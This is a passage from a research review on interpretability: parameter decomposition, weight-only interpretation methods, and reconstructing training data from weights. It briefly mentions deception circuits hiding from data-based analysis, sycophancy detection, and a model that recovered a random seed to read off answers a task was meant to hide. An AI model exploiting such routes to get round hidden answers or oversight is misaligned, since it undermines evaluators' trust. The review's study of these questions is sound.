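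If the two numbers are always equal, a single component is enough. It could send the average of x₁ and x₂ to both outputs. The rest of the matrix returns half the difference between x₁ and x₂, which is always zero on this data. But a component that copies x₁ to both outputs would work just as well. The two components differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0), where the first returns (0.5, 0.5) and the second returns (1, 1), so the data can't be used to choose between them.

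If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and are rarely zero, every rank-one piece of the matrix affects the output on almost every input. Computing the output therefore takes both pieces of any two-piece split, and all such splits are equally good. This suggests that the matrix is a single two-dimensional mechanism.

| Inputs | Components in use | Unused remainder |
|---|---|---|
| One number non-zero at a time | Two, one per input | None |
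| Both numbers equal | One, not unique | One piece, not unique |
| Both numbers vary freely | One inseparable block | None |

Experiments on a small trained network show the same dependence on data. The network passes five features through two dimensions, with an identity matrix in the middle. On the full data, Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents for this matrix, both used on nearly every input. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed the same kind of network on selected features. With one feature, they recovered only one subcomponent, which maps that feature's direction to itself. With three, they recovered the whole identity matrix.

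Decompositions can also differ for reasons other than data. In the "compressed computation" network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found a single 50-dimensional block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because its users chose a poor value for the number of components to keep per input.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

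*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token tables. Both the model and the decomposition were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them per token.

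The number of live subcomponents changed little when the researchers varied how many they provided. In a separate test, they provided from half to four times the original number, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time. This test counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the units they were given.

The live subcomponents don't capture everything the model does. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71 nats per token. Removing Δ but keeping all the subcomponents raised the loss to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance on each token raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

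The threshold for counting a subcomponent as alive also excludes rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that is fully important on one token in ten million, and unimportant on the rest, has an average importance of one in ten million and counts as dead. Yet it would have been important on about 1,300 of the roughly 13 billion tokens used to train the decomposition. The researchers recommend average importance because it usually shows a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents, while many subcomponents have occasional tiny scores that are meaningless.

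### Where unused mechanisms end up

The loss terms also imply what happens to a mechanism that the data never use. The following is a deduction from them rather than a reported result. Take again the network

y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5)

with both inputs between 0 and 1 in all the data. Its first weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, since the first neuron reads x₁ and the second reads x₂. The obvious split has one component for each neuron. The second neuron stays off however much we shrink its component, so that component has zero importance on every input. It is dead, although its weights are as large as those of the live one. The same weights could also go into Δ, but the penalty on Δ's size makes a dead component cheaper.

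Other splits satisfy the loss equally well. For example, the live component could send x₁ to the first neuron and 3x₁ to the second, while the dead one sends x₂ − 3x₁ to the second. The two components still add up to the identity matrix. On the data, the second neuron receives at most 3 under any ablation, which is below its threshold of 5. But deleting the dead component, which no example needed, would create a new trigger, because the input (2, 0) would then send 6 to the second neuron and the output would be 102 instead of 2.

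Nothing therefore makes a decomposition keep an unused mechanism in one piece or separate from others. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this when they ran the earlier algorithm on a single feature of the five-feature network. The live component had arbitrary weights for the other four features, and many dead components had non-zero weights. Dead components can also be spare capacity, but then their weights should be close to zero. In the small networks that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the surplus subcomponents did shrink almost to zero.

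### Ruling out a lookup table

Data can also make a decomposition look much better than it is. Suppose the inputs to the identity matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The two copying components work, but (1, 1) needs both. If we add a third component for (1, 1) that sends the average of x₁ and x₂ to both outputs, every input needs only one component. A fourth component, the negative of the third, makes the components sum to the identity matrix again and has zero importance on every input.

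*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an extreme version of this trick, in which each training example gets its own component, invented to produce the right output on that example. One more component, which no example needs, makes the components sum to the network's weights. This decomposition is perfectly accurate on the training data and uses only one component per example, but it is just a lookup table that could be built without studying how the network works internally.

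These decompositions work only if we remove all the supposedly unnecessary components together. If we remove only the fourth component on (1, 1) and keep the two copying components, the output becomes (2, 2). SPD and VPD therefore require every combination of full and partial ablations of the supposedly unnecessary components to preserve the output. If this holds, we can also combine explanations of separate inputs, because the components needed for one input don't change the output on another.

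There are too many combinations of ablations to test them all. SPD samples them at random, which can miss the worst cases. In the VPD experiments, when a decomposition was trained with random ablations alone, an adversary could make the decomposed model perform worse than random guessing. VPD therefore uses gradient ascent to search for the ablations that most change the model's predictions, adjusting how much of each subcomponent is kept.

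The adversary searches over ablations of the network by changing these fractions within the limits set by causal importance. It never changes the text, whereas an attacker would search over inputs. In the two-neuron example, no fraction between 0 and 1 can raise x₂ above 5, so adversarial training would never reveal the second term. Adversarial training makes the decomposition more reliable on the data but doesn't guarantee that it holds for other inputs.

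Even on the data, the language model's decomposition withstands only a limited search.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. By 160 steps, the adversary has therefore found ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

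The VPD researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. They argue that in a network with many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 0.3. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Complete robustness would require calling all 1,000 circuits important, although the network barely uses them.

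The test in the table applies the same fractions to every sequence in a batch of 128 to avoid exploiting such coincidences. An ablation tuned to the noise on one input should then fail on the others, while a systematic flaw in the decomposition would still show. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough. The researchers suggest deciding which ablations people will actually want to perform, and on which data. They concede that the inactive circuits contribute a little, so an explanation that leaves them out is only mostly faithful.

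### Reading attention from the subcomponents

Once VPD has found the subcomponents, some of the analysis can use their weights alone. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector, computed from the earlier one. Each score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, in which each pair contributes

(V_q·x) × (U_q·RU_k) × (V_k·x′)

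Here x and x′ are the activations at the current and earlier tokens, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls this product the data-dependent interaction strength. Only the middle factor is independent of the input.

The paper's static interaction strength uses this middle factor, multiplied by the lengths of V_q and V_k. Its sign is undetermined because negating both U_q and V_q flips the sign of the middle factor without changing the subcomponent. The researchers say they "cheat slightly" by taking one fact from data for each subcomponent, namely whether V·x is positive or negative on average when the subcomponent is important. With that sign, they can tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention.

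One pair interacted strongly and positively at short distances, but weakly or negatively at long distances, across several heads. This suggested that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. The researchers then ablated query subcomponents one at a time, and only ablating this pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, as predicted from the static analysis. But the static strength, like a virtual weight, could also be large for two subcomponents that never act on the same text, and the subcomponents themselves came from training on the Pile.

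### Decomposing on part of the data

The VPD researchers proposed decomposing a model on only part of its data, which would take less compute and recover only the relevant subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) had already applied SPD to isolated prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that such a decomposition can reproduce the model's output on those prompts and still be arbitrary on other inputs, for the same reason as when x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

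Their alternative uses two streams of data. A few subcomponents must reproduce the output on the target inputs while an adversary ablates Δ, whereas Δ stays fully in place on general text. The penalty on causal importance covers both streams, which discourages subcomponents from interfering with general text. Mechanisms never used on the target inputs go into Δ.

They applied this method to the same four-layer model, once with CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages) as the target and once with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model completes the prompts with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd".

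| Target data | Live subcomponents |
|---|---|
| The whole Pile | 9,972 |
| CSS code | 1,638 |
| Two prompts | 77 |

The same two prompts use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, compared with 77 in the targeted one. Part of the difference arises because a smaller target needs fewer subcomponents, but Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of it to merging. If two subcomponents always act together on the target, each with a constant strength, a single one can replace both. They stay separate in the full decomposition because other texts use one without the other.

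The components from related targets are fairly consistent. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on each prompt alone, they found strong matches for 69 of the 77 subcomponents. Of these, 18 had matches from the "numpy" prompt only, 19 from the "pandas" prompt only and 32 from both. Decompositions also differ between random seeds, so such comparisons need a baseline. Two full decompositions of this model had average best-match similarities of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Some of that difference is harmless, because a mechanism with several dimensions has no unique split into rank-one pieces.

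A stronger test is whether edits based on the components work outside the target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using the two prompts and general text, and found subcomponents specific to the prompts. When they removed these, the model could no longer complete the prompts, but its predictions on other text hardly changed. A decomposition using the two prompts alone also reproduced the model's output on them, but every subcomponent was important to other text as well, so removing any of them did widespread damage.

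Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method had not trained for this, so the swap's success is good evidence that these subcomponents carry the two associations.

Choosing a target can also hide mechanisms that the target does use. If either of two mechanisms can do the same job alone, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned to copy a number in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who deleted the recovered mechanism to erase a piece of knowledge might therefore leave the other mechanism working.

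### Relying more on activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not specify which components a model uses. Their method gives data a larger role by learning sparse features of the activations jointly with a rank-one weight component for each feature. Each component is on exactly when its feature is active. The components must reproduce the output of one weight matrix on the model's activations, rather than the output of the whole model.

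They tested the method on single matrices from three language models, using 2 billion tokens for each matrix. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four examples that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 62% for their components and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than chance. The method also worked on a matrix from Qwen3-8B.

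VPD may be hard to train on one matrix deep inside a large model, and a component that is easy to interpret could still misdescribe the weights. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's requirements that the components add up to the weights and survive independent ablation. The effects were mixed or negative, so they left both requirements out. Their loss therefore lacks a term that depends only on the weights and the test that excludes lookup tables.

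### Is the training data the right reference?

If components depend on data, the training data is the obvious choice. Braun and colleagues describe gradient descent as etching mechanisms into the weights. They use this as a reason to look for mechanisms in the weights, but it also supports using the training data to decompose those weights. Plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix only along directions its inputs span, so some training example must have contributed to whatever the matrix learned. On this view, a mechanism that no training input uses is mostly a leftover, and a decomposition loses little by leaving it split across components.

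This defence is strongest for a model trained in a single stage on public data, like the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Even in such a model, some weights may be left over from early training, and these can still affect the output on new inputs.

Most current language models are trained further after they learn to predict text, often on data that their developers don't publish. Decomposing such a model on ordinary text uses only part of the data that shaped it. A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worries that circuits for deception might be needed on perhaps one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, but much more often after the later training. If so, a decomposition on ordinary text could separate such a circuit from the rest of the network but would make it look unimportant. Data from the later stage would show how much the model relies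 on it. But if the model used the circuit on nearly every token of that data, the method could no longer separate it from other mechanisms that are always in use, just as it can't split the identity matrix when both inputs vary freely.

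## How well do methods that use no data work on trained models?

Parameter decomposition uses data to find the components of a network. Other methods start from units that already exist, such as the singular vectors of a weight matrix, the features of a transcoder or the individual weights. Someone still has to work out what each unit means. In Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier, the input pixels and output digits helped with this, but units deep inside a large model have no such labels.

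### Naming the directions of attention heads

*From Weights to Concepts* introduces SITH, a method for interpreting CLIP's image encoder. SITH uses SVD to split the product of each attention head's value and output matrices into pieces. It ignores how the head blends information, which depends on the image. The researchers studied the last four of CLIP's 24 layers, which contain 64 heads and 4,096 such pieces.

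Each piece writes along one direction of the residual stream. SITH can put that direction into words because CLIP places images and text in a shared space. It maps the direction into that space with CLIP's final matrix, then compares it with the vectors that CLIP's text encoder gives to 1.35 million concepts from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. SITH picks the closest concept, subtracts the part of the direction that this concept explains, and repeats with the remainder. From the second step on, it also favours concepts that resemble those already picked. One direction gets "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and two similar phrases. Another gets phrases such as "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggest the number two.

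Even 50 concepts do not reproduce every direction exactly, and the researchers suspect that the remainder is partly noise with no human meaning. Replacing the last layer's directions with the reconstructions hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on several image-classification datasets. The reconstructions were less accurate in earlier layers. The researchers suggest that features there are less like everyday concepts and that CLIP's final matrix translates them less well.

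They also used the names to edit the model, and tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds outside their natural habitats. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each direction's concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers removed every direction rated at least 3 out of 5.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
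| Remove random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove directions chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random edits is good evidence that the names pick out the right directions, but the advantage over the activation-based method is much smaller. Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage points on three datasets. Suppressing unsafe content raised the share of unsafe images that retrieved the matching safe caption from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 62.3%.

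SITH needs no example images, but several of its components come from data. People compiled the concept list, and CLIP learned its text encoder from captioned images. Image and text vectors also differ by a systematic offset, which SITH corrects by subtracting the average vector of a large image dataset. The concept list limits what SITH can find. Of the four lists the researchers tried, ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions. Two of the others leave out sexual and violent content, so SITH could not have used them to name the directions that encode it. As with any SVD done without data, a large singular value doesn't show that CLIP uses a direction much.

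The method can also describe a change in weights. After training the model further on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, the researchers applied SVD to the difference between the new and old matrices. The top directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers" for flowers and "english bulldog" for pets.

### Describing transcoder features

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, propose WeightLens, which describes the features of a language model's transcoders. It has three steps:

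1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector (e in the formula for virtual weights) by the table of token embeddings. Keep only extreme outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers. If one stands out, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature.
3. Run the model on each of these candidate tokens, and keep the ones that activate the feature.

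The third step guards against interference weights. It requires running the model but doesn't need a dataset. It tests each token by itself, so a description that passes may still fail when the token appears in a sentence.

WeightLens produced descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers compared about 250 descriptions per layer with ones that language models wrote after seeing texts that activate each feature. The WeightLens descriptions were generally at least as useful for writing new text that activates the feature. The activation-based descriptions did better on a test of whether the feature activates only on text that fits its description. WeightLens therefore seems to find real causes of a feature's activation but miss those that depend on context.

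WeightLens could describe few of the features in Gemma's layer 12, near the middle of the model, and most features there respond to very specific patterns in context. Some features in later layers link a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". Using data would not necessarily help with the features that WeightLens can't describe, because their activation-based descriptions also scored poorly.

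For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second method, CircuitLens, which uses a dataset. It collects texts that activate a feature and traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention. One feature in layer 12 activated on many seemingly unrelated things. The contributing tokens were earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this" and "former", so the feature appears to mark references to something already introduced. CircuitLens worked with 24 million tokens of text, but it produced its best descriptions with 2.3 billion.

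The features themselves also come from data, because researchers train transcoders on recorded activations.

### Models with fewer weights to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the main advantage as certainty that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

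Gao and colleagues used data to find circuits in these models. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task while all other units stayed at their average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

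The researchers hope people could eventually find such circuits without task data, by following connections from one understood unit to the next. For three circuits, they counted how many connections a person doing this would have to sort through.

| Task | Connections to the circuit's main parts | Could people trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Possibly not |
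| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 from minor parts | Unlikely |

A mechanism found on one set of inputs can predict behaviour on others. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal over the whole text, so the signal should fade in very long lists, and the complete model did fail on such lists.

However, searching for circuits with data from a single task can produce a false mechanism. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. That circuit needed about 30 units to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

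In another test, each prompt mentioned a man and a woman, and the correct pronoun matched the first person. A circuit can pass this test by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Pruning often found circuits that, like this rule, failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have used a different rule. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training. Drori's version of the method set removed units to zero instead of their average value, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

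### Can each weight have its own explanation?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and found the places in a broad sample of text where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these places to a language model, which wrote about 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight, the best function returned true whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

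To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f is true, and measured how much of the damage this avoided:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight acts only where f is true. A function f passes if letting the weight act only where f is true recovers at least 75% of the loss, and letting it act only where f is false recovers at most 25%. It must also be false on at least half of the text, because a function that is always true would recover all of the loss without explaining anything.

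A function might fit only the text used to find it, so the researchers also tested each weight's best function on new text. The strictest test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
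| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stays the same. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

Weights with larger effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The ordinary models had hardly any weights with an effect that large. For changes in loss below 0.000001, measurement noise makes the scores unreliable.

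Most of the functions check a single token. A neuron in the code model that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and different ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a function describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test the functions on text unlike the training data. Their method also needs data at every stage, including to explain the weights. WeightLens takes its units from data but uses weights to explain them.

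### Giving the weights to a language model

A language model might itself be able to read a network's mechanisms from its weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, all the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 per network. Ahmed gave the model no tools and withheld the names of the datasets and classes.

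Opus 5.5 did well at simple calculations within a layer. For example, these networks keep a running average of how much each channel's activations vary. The average starts at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old value. In some networks, Opus 5.5 found values near 0.9³, or 0.729, and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps.

Opus 5.5 was much less reliable about meanings. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal, and Opus 5.5 recognised the dataset partly from a pattern in the output weights that separates the two groups. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got them all wrong, for example mistaking the automobile and truck for a deer and a horse. In another session, it acknowledged that the weights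 showed which outputs belonged together but not which class each output represented.

Working from the weights of a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Opus 5.5 described the inputs as photographs of animals, with 70% confidence. It had found a real feature that responds to green and favours one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when the class was trees.

Most of these results come from single runs, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible in one reply. Ahmed describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which several experiments gave GPT-6 Astra more help, letting it write code or run the network. In that work, Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to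 please its user), but it succeeded when it could inspect their attention patterns, which depend on the input.

Training and outside code can make the calculations more reliable. *Weight Oracles* trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The language model's accuracy plateaued at 45% when it had to compute a whole MLP layer at once. It had learned to ignore the MLP's weights and guess from the layer's input, which the residual stream carries forward anyway. When it was given one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the nonlinearities, it predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that a language model can calculate with weights, but anyone could get the same outputs by running the transformer, and they don't explain its mechanism.

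### What people have read, and how they checked it

Most of these successes are near a model's inputs or outputs, where weights connect to something with a known meaning, such as a token or a colour. SITH works best in CLIP's last layer, next to the space that images and text share, and WeightLens works best on features that respond to particular tokens. According to its own report, Opus 5.5 read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. Researchers have mostly needed data to find mechanisms that depend on context or span several layers.

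Researchers have also needed inputs to check what a mechanism means. Without inputs, they could check only statements about the weights themselves. Ahmed's scripts, for instance, checked 164 items that Opus 5.5 had quoted against the weights and found two errors. Tests of meaning used images, class labels or text. WeightLens came closest to avoiding data, because it only has to try tokens from the model's own vocabulary.

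## Can the training distribution be recovered from the weights?

Gradient descent uses training examples to set a network's weights, so the inputs that weight-only methods lack may be recoverable from those weights. Model inversion is the attempt to reconstruct training inputs, or inputs like them, from a trained network. If it worked well, a researcher with only the weights could reconstruct the data and use it to rank the weights by importance, even if critics are right that only data show which weights matter. Some traces of the training data are visible without reconstruction, such as the digit strokes in the eigenvectors of bilinear classifiers.

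### Solving an equation for the training examples

The simplest kind of model inversion adjusts an input until the network is as confident as possible about some class. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) found that this produces blurry images typical of a class, but they recovered individual training images with a different method.

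Their method relies on a theorem about classifiers with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Let Φ(x) be the network's output, whose sign gives its answer. The theorem covers ReLU networks with no skip connections and no biases after the first layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the usual loss for this task. Once the loss is low enough that every training example is on the right side, the weights keep growing but their direction settles. Up to an overall scale, they approach

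θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(x₂) + …

Here ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at training example xᵢ, and no λᵢ is negative. Only examples on the margin, which the network classifies least decisively, can have a positive λᵢ. Gradient descent always moves weights along the gradients of training examples, but this equation is more useful because it involves only the final weights, since the initial weights become negligible as the weights grow during training.

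A network with one hidden layer shows why the equation can reveal an example. If neuron j has input weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight vⱼ, then

wⱼ/vⱼ = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ  and  bⱼ/vⱼ = Σ λᵢyᵢ

where both sums run over the examples that switch the neuron on. Suppose one neuron is on for examples A and B, and another is on for A only. Subtracting the other neuron's equations leaves λ_B y_B x_B and λ_B y_B, and dividing the first of these by the second gives x_B exactly.

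In practice, nobody knows which examples switch on which neurons, so Haim and colleagues search:

1. Start with twice as many random candidate images as there were training images, each with a label and a random λ.
2. Compute the weighted sum of gradients at the candidates and compare it with the network's weights.
3. Adjust the candidates and their λs to shrink the difference, with penalties for negative λs and for impossible pixel values.

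In a test with 20 points in the plane, the method recovered all 20, while ordinary inversion recovered seven. The main tests used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, each trained on 500 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, and its training images contain about 1.5 million numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns. The method recovered dozens of images in recognisable detail, with some noise.

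The conditions favoured reconstruction. The networks trained for a million passes through the data, mostly starting from very small first-layer weights. For each network, the researchers ran the search 100 times, which gave about 100,000 candidates, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training images, which someone with only the weights could not do. Even so, only examples on or near the margin were reconstructed well, and larger training sets made the task harder.

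*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to networks trained on 5,000 images, with ordinary weight decay instead of tiny initial weights. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), later work covered classifiers built on top of pretrained networks, but all these attacks work only on simple models trained on at most a few thousand examples.

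### Many datasets fit the same weights

If two examples have the same label and switch on the same neurons, the sums above depend only on their combined contribution. If they lie at x = 2 and x = 4 with λ = 1 each, a single example at x = 3 with λ = 2 gives the same sums. So do examples at x = 1 and x = 5 with λ = 1 each, provided they switch on the same neurons. The equation therefore doesn't determine how many examples there were. It also doesn't determine how often each one occurred, since the theorem's conditions are the same whether an image occurs in the training set once or a thousand times.

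Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the alternative training sets can lie arbitrarily far from the real data. Suppose no training example has any component along a direction u. Then the limiting first-layer weights have none either, so we can replace an example x with x + u and x − u, for u of any length, and give each half of x's λ without changing any of the sums.

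Knowledge about the inputs, such as the range of possible pixel values, rules out these alternatives. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search from points at other distances. The equation fitted about equally well each time, but the reconstructions were worse when the starting distance was further from 1. They also added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images before training and didn't account for it in the search. With a constant of 0.5, a few reconstructions vaguely resembled training images, and with a constant of 5 the attack failed completely.

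*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network is wide enough and its first layer stays random, a search for the training data finds a point near every training example. The proof assumes that the examples all lie at a known distance from the origin.

Their general method also uses the difference between the final and initial weights, and developers rarely publish the initial weights. They can sometimes be regenerated by working out the random seed from weights that training left unchanged. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra tasks on small networks that had some unchanged weights. Astra tried to work out the seed 25 times and succeeded 15 times. In one case, it then regenerated the initial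 weights and read off the answers that the task was meant to hide.

### Averages stored inside the network

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel of activations using its mean and variance. During training, these layers keep running averages of both, and the finished network uses the stored values. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepInversion, a method that starts from random noise and adjusts a batch of images until the network assigns them the chosen classes and the means and variances of their activations match the stored ones in every batch-normalization layer.

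The images look realistic, and other networks can classify them. VGG-11 correctly classified 80.1% of the images made from a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 6.7% of images made without the stored averages. Yin and colleagues also used reconstructed images to choose which filters to prune from ResNet-50 and to retrain the pruned network. The unpruned network correctly classifies 76.1% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

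| Images used for pruning and retraining | 20% of filters removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| 127,000 photographs from MS COCO | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| 9,900 photographs from PASCAL VOC | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| DeepInversion | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepInversion, improved for variety | 73.3% | 60.7% |

Reconstructed images were nearly as good as real ones for light pruning, but for heavy pruning a large set of photographs from another source did better. The test used the same images to choose filters and to retrain the network, so it doesn't separate the effects of these two steps.

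DeepInversion relies on the stored averages, which are a summary of the training data. Training records them as images pass through the network, whereas it sets the other weights by reducing the loss. The normalization layers in most language models store no such averages, because they compute their statistics afresh for each token. DeepInversion also doesn't recover how common each class was, because the researcher chooses the class of each generated image.

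Sometimes the covariance that data-weighted methods need can be calculated from the averages. The variance of a filter's output is fᵀCf, where f is the filter's weights and C is the covariance of its inputs. If three filters compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and their stored variances are 4, 1 and 7, then the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is (7 − 4 − 1)/2 = 1. In one of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks, Astra had to adapt a pet-breed classifier to photographs with missing colour values, without seeing any photographs. It solved 96 equations of this kind for C, used C to estimate the missing colour values from the known ones, and passed 49 of 50 tests.

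### Finding text that resembles the training data

Haim and colleagues' search adjusts its candidates in small steps, which doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects real texts from a large pool to approximate the data used in fine-tuning. The method also needs the base model, which is the model before that fine-tuning. It calculates how training on each text would change the last layer's weights, then picks texts one at a time so that their combined effect points from the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned ones. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model first labels the texts.

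To test the selection, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on 1,000 selected texts. The last column shows the result with the real data. For the classification tests, the texts were selected from a pool of Wikipedia passages.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
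| Film reviews, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The difference between the two sets of weights clearly contains information about the data, but for the smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well (2.63). The selected texts also work better as substitutes for the training data than as reconstructions of it. On a measure of distance between collections of text, the selected passages scored 1.07 for the news task, compared with 1.11 for random ones. The distance fell to 0.685 when the researchers replaced selected texts with real training examples.

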